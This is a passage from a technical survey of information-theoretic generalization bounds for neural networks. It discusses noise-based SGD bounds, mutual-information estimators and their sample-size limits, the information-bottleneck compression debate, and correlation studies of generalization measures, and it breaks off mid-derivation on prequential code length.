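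Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 models at each setting, with capped cross-entropy as the loss. They report a bound "only a few percentages looser than the truth". It tracked the gap as they varied the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay.

This is less impressive than it sounds. A parameter $\lambda$ in their formula controls how strongly the shift cancels $D$, and the batch-size and learning-rate results use $\lambda=10^9$, which cancels it almost completely. In the limit $A=-D$, the shifted weights are the random starting weights plus a fixed vector. They don't depend on the training set, so their gap is zero, and so is the information term. But the penalty is the difference between the gap of the real weights and that of the shifted ones, which is now just the gap of the real weights. The bound then says that the gap is at most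 itself, much like the exact Jensen–Shannon formula for CMI. What Peng and colleagues compute is a second-order approximation of this penalty, using gradients on validation images. They acknowledge that the information term nearly vanishes and consider the reliance on population gradients their main limitation. The close agreement is therefore not evidence that low information explains why these networks generalize. (The same device also gives a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for gradient descent on convex problems where older information bounds fail.)

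### Noise that adapts to the training history

The analyses of Neu and colleagues and of Wang and Mao require the imaginary noise to follow a schedule fixed in advance. This is awkward because gradients are large at the start of training, while sensitivity to noise matters most at the end, and both vary across weights. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise at each step depend on past weights, batches and gradients, but not on the current batch.

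If the shape of the noise depends on past steps, it can reveal information about the training data, because those steps depended on the data. The proof compares the noisy path with a reference that has no access to the training set. If the two use noise of different shapes, the bound contains an additional KL divergence. For a variance that is off by a factor $r$, this divergence is $\frac12(r-1-\ln r)$ nats per weight. A 10 per cent mismatch in the noise variance of every weight in the small Inception network would add about 3,900 nats at each step, whereas a generalization gap of 5 percentage points allows 250 nats for the entire training. Even a 1 per cent mismatch would add 41 nats per step.

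The extra term disappears if the reference can use the same noise, for example because the noise shape is fixed, comes from public data, or can be worked out from the noisy path. Partohaghighi states this condition clearly, but the condition removes much of the freedom that made adaptive noise attractive. Partohaghighi describes the numerical part of the work, which illustrates stand-ins for the terms of the bound, as an optional diagnostic.

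### Adam, large batches and long training

Many networks are trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight using a running average of its past squared gradients. The step sizes therefore depend on the data, but the theorem of Neu and colleagues requires a learning-rate schedule fixed independently of the data. They expect an extension is possible but don't prove one. Partohaghighi allows imaginary noise with an Adam-like shape, but the weights still follow plain SGD. The framework of Peng and colleagues covers Adam because each update can be any function of the past, but its tightest version has the circularity described above.

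Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, is easier to handle. Pensia and colleagues treat the weights and their velocity as one longer vector with noise in both, which doubles their limit on the information. Averaging the weights over the last part of training often makes the result more stable, but Neu and colleagues see no simple way to reflect this benefit in their bound, because the bound already includes the information in the whole path.

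Batch size is a problem for most of these results. The bound of Neu and colleagues improves as batches grow, up to a size of about $\sqrt n$, but they note that larger batches tend to give worse networks in practice. Peng and colleagues correct this trend, but their information term still changes in the wrong direction as the learning rate varies.

The bound of Haghifam and colleagues is best for long training because it can level off, while the others add a positive amount at each step. But it requires noise to actually be added to the weights, and their version computes every gradient on the full training set.

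## Estimating information inside a trained network

The analyses of SGD bound the information in the weights without estimating it, but evaluating a bottleneck bound requires estimating $I(X;Z)$ for a trained network from a finite number of images.

The mutual information between a network's input and a hidden layer is hard to estimate. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs it is usually infinite, so an estimator has to add something the network lacks, such as bins or noise. A hidden layer can also take far more values than any dataset has images. When the estimate is used in a guarantee, underestimating is worse than overestimating, because it makes the bound on the generalization gap too small and possibly false.

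### Bins, kernels and nearest neighbours

Binning divides the range of each hidden unit into $m$ intervals. The binned layer's information about the input is then its entropy. The plug-in estimate computes this entropy from the observed frequency of each pattern of bins. The estimate depends on $m$, since it cannot exceed $d\log m$ for a layer of $d$ units.

The estimate also depends on the number of samples. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) drew 1,000 samples of vectors made of up to 20 independent bits. For 20 fair bits the true entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate levels off at $\log_2 1000\approx10$, the value it takes when all samples differ. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight bits per vector. They consider the 10,000 test images of MNIST enough for a layer of at most ten binary units. Ten units with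 30 bins each have about $6\times10^{14}$ possible patterns, far more than 10,000 images can cover.

Kernel density estimators assume noise instead of bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, use one by Kolchinsky and Tracey. It imagines Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on top of the hidden vectors $h_1,\dots,h_P$ of $P$ images and limits the information, in nats, by

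$$-\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P\ln\left(\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^P e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the vectors form $K$ tight clusters of equal size that lie far apart, the formula gives $\ln K$. If all $P$ vectors lie far apart, it gives $\ln P$, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 images. Replacing $2\sigma^2$ with $8\sigma^2$ turns the formula into a lower limit. Both limits are calculated as if the $P$ images were the only ones that exist, so they don't show how far off the estimate might be for the whole distribution.

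The assumed noise also has no natural size. Multiplying a linear or ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But for a linear unit whose values are initially Gaussian with variance 1, this rescaling raises the information from 1.7 to 5.0 bits if the noise variance stays at 0.1.

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer the entropy of a layer from the distance between each hidden vector and its $k$th closest neighbour. Closely spaced points imply high density and therefore low entropy. This works poorly in high dimensions, where a sample leaves most of the space empty. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of estimator on random two-layer networks with 1,000 units per layer, using a formula that is exact in the limit of large networks for comparison.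 With 1,000 samples, both overestimated the entropy. In ReLU networks, both estimates also grew with the size of the weights at the rate for a linear network, which is twice the correct rate.

### Neural estimators and the logarithm of the sample size

Another approach trains a second network to estimate the mutual information, which equals $D(P\|Q)$, where $P$ is the distribution of inputs paired with their own hidden values and $Q$ is the distribution after shuffling the pairs. By the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, $E_P[f]-\ln E_Q[e^f]$ is at most $D(P\|Q)$ for any suitable function $f$. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) uses a neural network for $f$ and trains it to maximize this difference on $N$ samples from each distribution.

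An estimate computed from exact averages cannot exceed the true information, but one computed from samples can. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) explains why. Suppose $f$ is 100 on every matched pair in the sample and 0 on every shuffled pair, so the estimate is 100 nats. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a 25 per cent chance of not appearing among $N$ shuffled pairs. If $f$ is also 100 on that event, the true second term is at least $100-\ln N$, which would leave an estimate of at most $\ln N$. A sample of 50,000 pairs can therefore justify no more than $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$ of the 100 nats. Evaluating $f$ on fresh pairs prevents errors from memorizing the sample, but the fresh pairs can still miss rare events.

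The paper that introduced MINE contains a theorem that the required sample size grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the exponential of a bounded quantity but uses the range of the quantity itself. Once this is corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially with the quantity's range.

Their main theorem covers every possible estimator. Let $B$ be any rule that computes a number from $N$ independent samples of two variables, and suppose that for every distribution this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99 per cent. Then for every distribution and $N\ge50$,

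$$B\le 2\ln N+5\text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 96 per cent.

| Samples | Highest possible plug-in estimate (bits) | Limit on a 99 per cent lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 34 |
| 50,000 | 15.6 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 47 |

Suppose a hidden layer retains 100 bits about each image. No method that is reliable for all distributions can certify more than 34 of those bits from 10,000 images. Certifying all 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion images.

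Small samples cannot distinguish between large entropies. If a variable has an astronomical number of equally likely values, $N$ samples will all be different. If it has only $70N^2$ equally likely values, the samples will still all be different more than 99 per cent of the time, because there are about $N^2/2$ pairs of samples and each pair matches with probability $1/(70N^2)$. The entropy in the second case is $2\ln N+4.2$ nats, so a lower bound that must hold in the second case cannot be higher than this in the first. Mutual information is at most the entropy of either variable, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

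One can avoid this limit by assuming something about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee, writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimating each entropy from how well a trained model predicts the data. The difference between the estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but in their synthetic tests it was more accurate than the variational lower bounds.

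A generalization guarantee needs an upper limit on the information, which is easier to obtain. For a deterministic encoder with discrete outputs, the information is $H(Z)$, and the average length of $Z$ in any fixed code is at least that. If no code word is longer than 1,000 bits, 10,000 fresh images are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true average length is at most 12 bits above the measured one. The resulting limit is low only if the code describes the hidden values briefly, and there may be no such code for a wide layer that gives every image a different value.

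### Two phases of training

The best-known use of these estimators was to track hidden layers during training, rather than to compute a bound. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used a toy problem with two classes and 4,096 equally likely 12-bit inputs. Their network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units and two outputs. They sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between $-1$ and 1, then plotted $I(X;Z)$ against $I(Y;Z)$ for each layer in a diagram called the information plane. Sample size is not a problem here because one can run all 4,096 inputs through the network.

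Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks from different starting weights, each on a random 85 per cent of the inputs. In the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, $I(X;Z)$ fell. They called these the fitting and compression phases, and believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

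Their explanation relies on noise in SGD. Early on, the gradients from different batches are similar, and the weights drift towards a lower training error. At around epoch 350, the differences between these gradients become larger than the average gradient, and from then on the weights move randomly among settings with low error. They argue that this diffusion maximizes the uncertainty about the input given the hidden layer, which is the same as minimizing $I(X;Z)$.

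One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own experiments fits their account poorly. When they trained on 5 per cent of the inputs, the layers also compressed the input, but lost information about the label as they did so. They attribute this overfitting largely to the compression.

### Saturated units in the outermost bins

Saxe and colleagues ran the original code and reproduced the original result. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, using 100 bins between the lowest and highest activity during training, and the compression phase disappeared. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU with the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators on the toy problem, and with the kernel estimator on MNIST, using a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units.

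A network with one hidden unit shows why. Its input $X$ is a standard Gaussian, and its hidden value $\tanh(wX)$ is sorted into 30 bins. At $w=1$ the values spread almost evenly over the bins, and the binned information is about 4.9 bits. At $w=10$, 87 per cent of inputs give values in the two outermost bins, near $-1$ and 1, and the information is about 2.0 bits. It approaches 1 bit as $w$ grows further. The exact information is infinite throughout. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a binned tanh unit first gains information and then loses it. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its binned information only rises.

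The choice of bins matters as much as the choice of unit. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly in the input to each tanh unit instead of in its output, most layers no longer compressed. With bins as fine as machine precision, the estimated information in most layers stayed at $\log_2 4096=12$ bits throughout training.

They also tested whether diffusion explains the compression. They trained tanh networks on all examples at once, which removes the randomness of SGD, and the networks compressed just as much. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because random wandering maximizes the uncertainty about which weights a run ends with, whereas $I(X;Z)$ concerns the uncertainty about inputs for one given set of weights. This objection seems to me the most damaging part of the critique because it doesn't depend on any estimator.

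Compression and generalization did not always occur together. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the toy data compressed but overfitted. Linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units did not compress, yet some of them generalized well. The information in these linear networks has an exact formula if one assumes Gaussian noise.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the public review forum that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and showed a ReLU network with both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the exchange and classify earlier experiments on the question, including those by both sides. Six studies observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

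### Real noise and clusters

When the bins or noise exist only in the calculation, the two sides have no correct value to agree on. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore put the noise into the network. Every hidden unit adds Gaussian noise to its output during training and use, so $I(X;Z)$ is finite and describes the network that runs. On MNIST, a convolutional network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

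The estimator passes inputs through the noisy network many times and computes the entropy of the resulting mixture of Gaussians. Its error has a proven bound that falls like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of samples $n$ but grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one curve on the toy problem, the theorem requires 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 0.8. The experiment used 4 million, after a check showed that more samples made no difference.

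A single noisy tanh unit shows what the estimate responds to. It receives one of four equally likely inputs, $-3$, $-1$, 1 or 3, and only the last belongs to the second class. While the four outputs are further apart than the noise, the mutual information between input and output is $\ln4=1.39$ nats. As the weight grows, the first three outputs get so close to $-1$ that the noise hides the differences between them, and the information falls to 0.56 nats. Compression therefore means that outputs have clustered closely relative to the noise. With much larger noise, the first three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the classes separate.

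On the toy problem with tanh units and noise of 0.005, $I(X;Z)$ rose as the hidden values spread out, then fell as they clustered in the corners. With a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, most units did not saturate and the compression disappeared. ReLU networks also compressed very little. The penalized tanh network classified 98 per cent of test inputs correctly, compared with 97 per cent for the unpenalized one. The unpenalized network's test loss also rose from about epoch 3,200, while two of its layers continued to compress.

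Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned curves tracked clustering. This holds for small layers. But for a convolutional network without added noise on MNIST, binning gave about $\ln 10{,}000=9.2$ nats for every layer and epoch, even with two bins per unit, because nearly every image produced a different pattern. Yet the distances between hidden vectors showed that images of the same class were moving closer together.

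### Solvable and quantized networks

Gabrié and colleagues avoid sampling in much larger networks. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that reduces the entropy of a very wide layer to an optimization over a few numbers. The method needs weight matrices that look random apart from how strongly they stretch different directions, so during training they adjust only the stretching factors and keep the initial directions fixed. They proved the formula for two layers with Gaussian random weights and checked it against exact values for linear networks during training.

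In the synthetic data, a random linear map turned 100 Gaussian numbers into an input of 500 numbers, with a little noise, and the label was the sign of the first Gaussian number. The networks had hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 units, alternately linear and nonlinear. After a short rise at the start of training, $I(X;Z)$ fell in every hidden layer, with both ReLU and a piecewise linear version of tanh. Test accuracy reached 99.1 and 99.6 per cent.

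So ReLU networks can compress. The 99 numbers that are irrelevant to the label may not be the reason, because when Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 70 irrelevant inputs out of 100, the total information kept rising even as the information about those inputs fell. Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and generalization. In their network with tanh-like units, two layers did not compress at first, and test accuracy did not lag behind training accuracy during that phase. Their results still depend on an assumed noise of variance 0.00001, which the networks themselves did not contain.

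Lorenzen and colleagues make the network itself discrete. During training, the network rounds each unit's output to one of $2^k$ evenly spaced values and passes only the rounded value to later layers. One can then compute $I(X;Z)$ exactly on the toy problem's 4,096 inputs. The output layer compressed in all experiments. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU.

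Lorenzen and colleagues take this to show that the original finding was not an artefact of binning, and that the critics were right that some networks do not compress. That is fair, but the measurements are exact only for the rounded network. Rounding to evenly spaced levels merges the outputs of saturated tanh units, just as the 30 bins did. The rounded network loses the information this removes, whereas the 2017 network passed it on to the next layer. They also found that networks with many units per layer lose almost no information even at low precision.

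Nothnagel and Geiger go down to one bit per unit. They trained 375 networks with binary fully connected layers on the toy problem, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated the information only for layers narrow enough for the plug-in estimate. In most experiments it ended at least 25 per cent below its maximum. One network on MNIST finished just above $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits, or about one pattern per digit. However, in the networks they plot, the maximum comes in the first epoch, and on CIFAR-10 most of the fall came early. Their measure counts such early losses too, so it does not establish a separate second phase. (Nor did compressed layers consistently go with better accuracy.)

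For larger networks, results still vary with the estimator. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases for a ReLU network on MNIST. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) first reduces inputs and noisy layer outputs to four numbers each. It finds no clear large-scale compression, and the number of phases differs between layers. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) finds that layer entropy rises and then falls in VGG16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still teach the two phases, with the caveat that finite values in the information plane generally require an added choice such as binning or noise. Compression occurs in some networks, but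 it looks very unlikely to be a general law of training.

### Measuring something else

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace $I(X;Z)$ with a quantity built on synergy, the information that input features carry only in combination. For features $X^1,\dots,X^N$ they define it as

$$I(X;Y)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(I(X^{-i};Y)+I(X^i;Y)\big),$$

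where $X^{-i}$ is the input without feature $i$. If $Y$ records whether two fair bits differ, the synergy is 1 bit. If $Y$ is a copy of the first bit, it is zero. Their complexity term applies this idea to the network's outputs, reweighted to emphasize correct ones.

Westphal and colleagues found that this term falls late in training for all five activation functions they tried on the toy problem, whereas the binned $I(X;Z)$ fell only for tanh. They report similar curves for image networks on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. But the new term gives one curve per training run instead of one per layer, and it describes how features combine to produce correct outputs, so its fall does not mean that a hidden layer retains less about the input. They still use binning, because other estimators would be too slow to run throughout training, and they claim only to follow trends.

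In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure reconstruction accuracy instead of Shannon information. They train a decoder, usually a linear one, to reconstruct small patches of a convolutional layer's input from the layer's output, and report the share of variance it recovers on new images, $R^2$. The method takes little enough computation that they could apply it to nine standard networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, $R^2$ was close to 1 at the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Much of this drop comes from the architecture, since the decoder recovers less from layers with few outputs relative to the variety of their inputs. Compared with random weights, trained weights gave higher recoverability in some networks and lower in others.

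Recoverability and information can differ greatly. If $x$ is symmetric around zero and a layer outputs $|x|$, only the sign is lost, and for continuous $x$ the mutual information between $x$ and $|x|$ is infinite. Yet the guess for $x$ that minimizes squared error is always zero, so $R^2$ is zero. Spiridonov and colleagues state that they are not estimating mutual information. They also compare each layer with its own input, not with the original image, and only in networks that have finished training, so their results cannot show whether there is a compression phase.

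## Testing whether the estimates follow the generalization gap

An estimate that is far from the true information can still be useful if it is larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. To test this, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute the estimate and the gap for each, and check whether the two rise together. A strong correlation would suggest that the theory captures something relevant to generalization, though it wouldn't make the estimate a guarantee.

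### What a correlation across networks can show

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues set the pattern for such studies in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as depth, batch size and learning rate). They then compared about 40 measures of complexity with the generalization gap, using Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap.

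A measure can get a high $\tau$ for trivial reasons. In this collection, a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random would reach 0.362, more than the 0.293 of a standard PAC-Bayes measure. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then average over the groups and then over the seven hyperparameters. With this averaging, the depth-based measure's score falls to 0.11, while the PAC-Bayes measure's score rises to 0.360.

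A measure may track the gap only because both have a common cause. For example, a higher learning rate may lower both. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues calculate how much the measure reduces the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. Their best measure is based on how large a change in the weights a network tolerates, relative to the size of the weights. It removes 5.4 per cent of the remaining uncertainty in the least favourable case. For comparison, the true gap with added random noise (standard deviation 5 percentage points) removes 5.0 per cent. This test does not prove causation, because the other five hyperparameters can still act as common causes.

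Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01. This rule matters because if they had trained all networks for the same number of epochs, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation generalize better but often cannot reach the target loss, so any measure that reflects the training loss would seem to predict generalization when it only reflected whether augmentation was used.

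A good average can also hide settings where a measure fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, compared pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, with ten random seeds for each setting, and recorded how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different width. Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every seed on at least one pair of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them failed on some changes in depth and width.

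A measure can even appear in a valid bound and closely follow the generalization gap without affecting the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose error one can bound by the length of its weight vector. Doubling all the weights after training makes the bound worse but leaves every prediction the same. A measure can also change greatly in deep networks with little change in the error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and computed the path norm, which measures the total strength of the connections along all paths through a network. Replacing SGD with Adam at the same learning rate changed the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on the smallest training sets, while the test error hardly changed. A correlation found with one training method may therefore not hold for another.

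### Small networks with a fixed amount of compression

In their theorem for trained encoders, Kawaguchi and colleagues add the superfluous information in a hidden layer, $I(X;Z|Y)$, to the encoder's information about the training set. They test experimentally whether this sum predicts the generalization gap better than either term alone.

In the simplest experiment, the inputs are clustered points in the plane from five classes, and each training set has only 50 points. The second-to-last layer outputs random values from a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network computes, so $I(X;Z)$ is finite. Kawaguchi and colleagues held the estimate of $I(X;Z)$ near 1.5 during training, about half its usual value, to see what else might explain differences in the gap. They trained 216 networks and kept the 180 with training accuracy of at least 85 per cent.

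Estimating the weight term requires the distribution of weights that training would return for a given training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues approximate it with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through during training. Call this Gaussian $p_s$ for training set $s$. One would then compare the log-density of sampled weights under their own $p_s$ with the logarithm of their average density over all training sets. For numerical stability, they average the logarithms instead. By Jensen's inequality this can only raise the result, which becomes

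$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{s'}D(p_s\|p_{s'}),$$

where $N$ is the number of training sets, three in this experiment and five in the later one on CIFAR-10.

Without this change, the estimate could never exceed $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats for five training sets, because the weights can at most identify which of the five was used. The average KL divergence has no such limit. For Gaussians, it mostly measures how far apart the weights end up when the training data change, relative to how much they fluctuate within one run.

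The table gives Pearson correlations with the gap in loss. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 |
| Weight term up to the chosen layer | 0.02 |
| Superfluous information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ | 0.38 |
| Sum of the two | 0.02 |
| Sum after rescaling the weight term | 0.41 |

In the plain sum, the weight term is so much larger that the other term makes no difference. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore multiplied the weight term by a constant that gives both terms the same average, on the grounds that different estimators produce values on different scales. This is reasonable for prediction, but the rescaled sum is no longer the quantity in the theorem, which adds the two terms in the same unit.

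The improvement from 0.38 to 0.41 is also small given how few networks were tested. The count of 216 includes every configuration twice, once for each of the two sample sizes used to estimate the representation term, so the correlations in the table appear to rest on about 90 networks. A correlation of 0.4 then has a standard error of about 0.09, although the difference between two measures on the same networks is more precise. The table also uses the larger sample, 500 points drawn from the known data source. A user might have only the 50 training points, and with those the correlation for a closely related estimate of $I(X;Z|Y)$ dropped from 0.32 to 0.04.

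Further experiments gave mixed results. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 144 networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST without fixing $I(X;Z)$. On MNIST the best sum reached 0.76 without rescaling and 0.64 with it. On FashionMNIST it reached 0.33 without rescaling and 0.65 with it. The better version beat either term alone on both datasets, but one can't tell which version is better without knowing the gaps. In another experiment with 216 toy networks, they estimated $I(X;Z)$ by sorting each unit's output into ten bins. The representation term alone reached 0.30, and adding the weight term reduced this to 0.24. When training also penalized the information in the hidden layer, no measure of either kind exceeded 0.09.

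### 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10

The main experiment uses networks closer to practical ones. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks of three depths (56, 83 and 110 layers), with three batch sizes, three strengths of weight decay, five training sets of 15,000 images and four random seeds. They estimated the information at five points in each network, from the input to the last hidden layer, with noise added only for the calculation. As in the theorem, they took the layer with the smallest sum. This time they did not rescale, but in the best version they also averaged the weight term over random seeds. (This version averages logarithms on both sides of the difference, so it is no longer certain to be an upper limit on the information.)

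| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Spearman, loss gap | Pearson, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight information, whole network | 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.08 |
| Same, averaged over seeds | 0.29 | 0.537 | 0.12 |
| $I(X;Z)$, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.848 | 0.18 |
| $I(X;Z)$, smallest over layers | 0.72 | 0.715 | 0.57 |
| Combined, smallest over layers | 0.85 | 0.863 | 0.76 |
| Training loss alone | −0.84 | −0.808 | −0.87 |

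The combined measure has a much higher Pearson correlation than either the representation term or the whole-network weight information in Xu and Raginsky's bound. On Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, the average of $I(X;Z)$ over the layers is almost as good as the combined measure, with 0.848 compared to 0.863. The result also depends on the noise used for the estimate. With noise scaled to the largest activation in each layer, the smallest $I(X;Z)$ alone has a Pearson correlation of 0.8515 with the loss gap, nearly the same as the 0.8511 of the best combined measure in the table.

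The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. All networks trained for 200 epochs, a design that Jiang and colleagues warned against, and their final training accuracy ranged from 54 to 100 per cent. A network that fits its training set poorly has a small gap almost by definition, and the training loss alone predicts the gap about as well as the combined measure does. For the gap in classification error, the training loss is clearly the better predictor, with an absolute correlation of 0.87 against 0.76. Information about the input or the training set may well improve the prediction for networks with equal training loss, but these correlations cannot show whether it does.

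Part of the sum's improvement over the representation term alone may come from the choice of layer, rather than from the reason the theorem suggests. For one network, Kawaguchi and colleagues list the values at every layer. The sum is smallest right after the first convolution, where it is 21,504 and the representation term makes up 83 per cent of it. The representation term alone is smallest at the last hidden layer, so the comparison between the two measures uses different layers. The published tables give the representation term alone at the first and last of the five layers, but not at the one after the first convolution.

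These values are far too large for the bounds to guarantee anything. With 15,000 training images, a sum of 21,504 contributes at least 100 per cent to the bound before the constants are included. The estimated weight information of the whole network is 5.8 million, which would put Xu and Raginsky's bound above 1,000 per cent.

### Prequential code length and regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026), propose a measure of complexity that does not require estimating mutual information. It is the number of bits a network needs to transmit the training labels while it is still learning them.

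Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of images that they both have. They start with identical untrained networks. Alice encodes the first label using the probabilities her network assigns to it, which takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the correct label has probability $p$. Both then train on that label, and Alice encodes the second one with the updated network. They continue until Bob has all the labels. Bob also ends up with the final network, because he has trained on the same data, although Alice never sent any weights. The total number of bits is the prequential code length $L_{\text{preq}}$.

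For example, take four labels with two classes. If the network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 in turn, they cost 1, 0.415, 0.152 and 0.074 bits, or 1.64 bits in total. Now suppose the final network, trained on all four, gives each correct label a probability of 0.98. With that network already in hand, the labels would have cost only $\hat L=0.12$ bits. The prequential regret is the difference,

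$$R=L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L=1.52\text{ bits}.$$

If the labels were coin flips, the network could do no better than to give each one a probability of 0.5, so $L_{\text{preq}}$ would average at least 4 bits. A network that memorized these labels equally well would have a regret of about 3.9 bits.

This code suits deep networks because it doesn't depend on how many weights they have. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used it to encode the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of the length needed without a model. In practice, one retrains the network only at certain points and encodes the labels in blocks. If one plots the loss on each new example against the number of examples seen, the regret is roughly the area between this curve and the final loss. Two recent papers, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity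 Bias* (2026), interpret this area as the description length of the final model, though the first calls this interpretation a heuristic.

### When regret limits the description length of the weights

Yang and colleagues try to replace the heuristic with a theorem. Let $x$ be the training inputs, $y$ their labels and $w$ the trained weights. Let $T(w|x)$ be the probability that training on these inputs returns $w$ when the labels are drawn from their true distribution $P(y|x)$. A code based on $T$ describes $w$ in $\log_2(1/T(w|x))$ bits.

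If training is deterministic, $x$ and $y$ determine $w$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\log_2\frac1{T(w|x)}=\log_2\frac1{P(y|x)}-\log_2\frac1{T(y|x,w)}.$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the labels that remains given the inputs and the weights. Yang and colleagues assume it is at least $\hat L$. The description length of the weights is then at most $\log_2(1/P(y|x))-\hat L$. No code for the labels is shorter on average than one based on their true distribution, so the description length is on average at most the regret, $L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L$.

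Yang and colleagues say that the assumption holds in typical training, where many different label sequences lead to the same weights, and fails if the network underfits or memorizes strongly. They also note that one cannot check it directly. But it looks doubtful for ordinary deterministic training, because the last digits of the weights, together with the inputs, would normally identify the labels and leave no uncertainty about them. There is also no uncertainty if each image has only one possible label. When no uncertainty remains, the assumption requires $\hat L$ to be exactly zero, but a network that outputs softmax probabilities never gives a label a probability of exactly 1.

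A slightly weaker statement needs no such assumption. Given the inputs, deterministic training computes the weights from the labels, so the weights cannot contain more information than the labels do. Their average description length is therefore at most the average of $L_{\text{preq}}$. For a network with a training loss near zero, that is almost the same as the regret. (For random training, the same argument limits the information that the weights contain about the labels, given the inputs.)

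### The formal bounds allow a test error of 100 per cent

Yang and colleagues relate description length to test error using Blum and Langford's game, in which Bob has all the training and test inputs but does not know which are which. The code based on $T(w|x)$ depends on the training inputs, so Alice must first tell Bob which inputs those are. With $n$ training examples and $m$ test examples, there are $\binom{n+m}{n}$ possible splits, so identifying the right one adds $\log \binom{n+m}{n}$ to the message length.

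This cost makes the bound vacuous. For a network without training errors, their theorem for deterministic training allows $b$ test errors as long as

$$\frac{\binom{m}{b}}{\binom{n+m}{b}}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta}{2\binom{n+m}{n}}\,2^{-2E[R]/\delta}.$$

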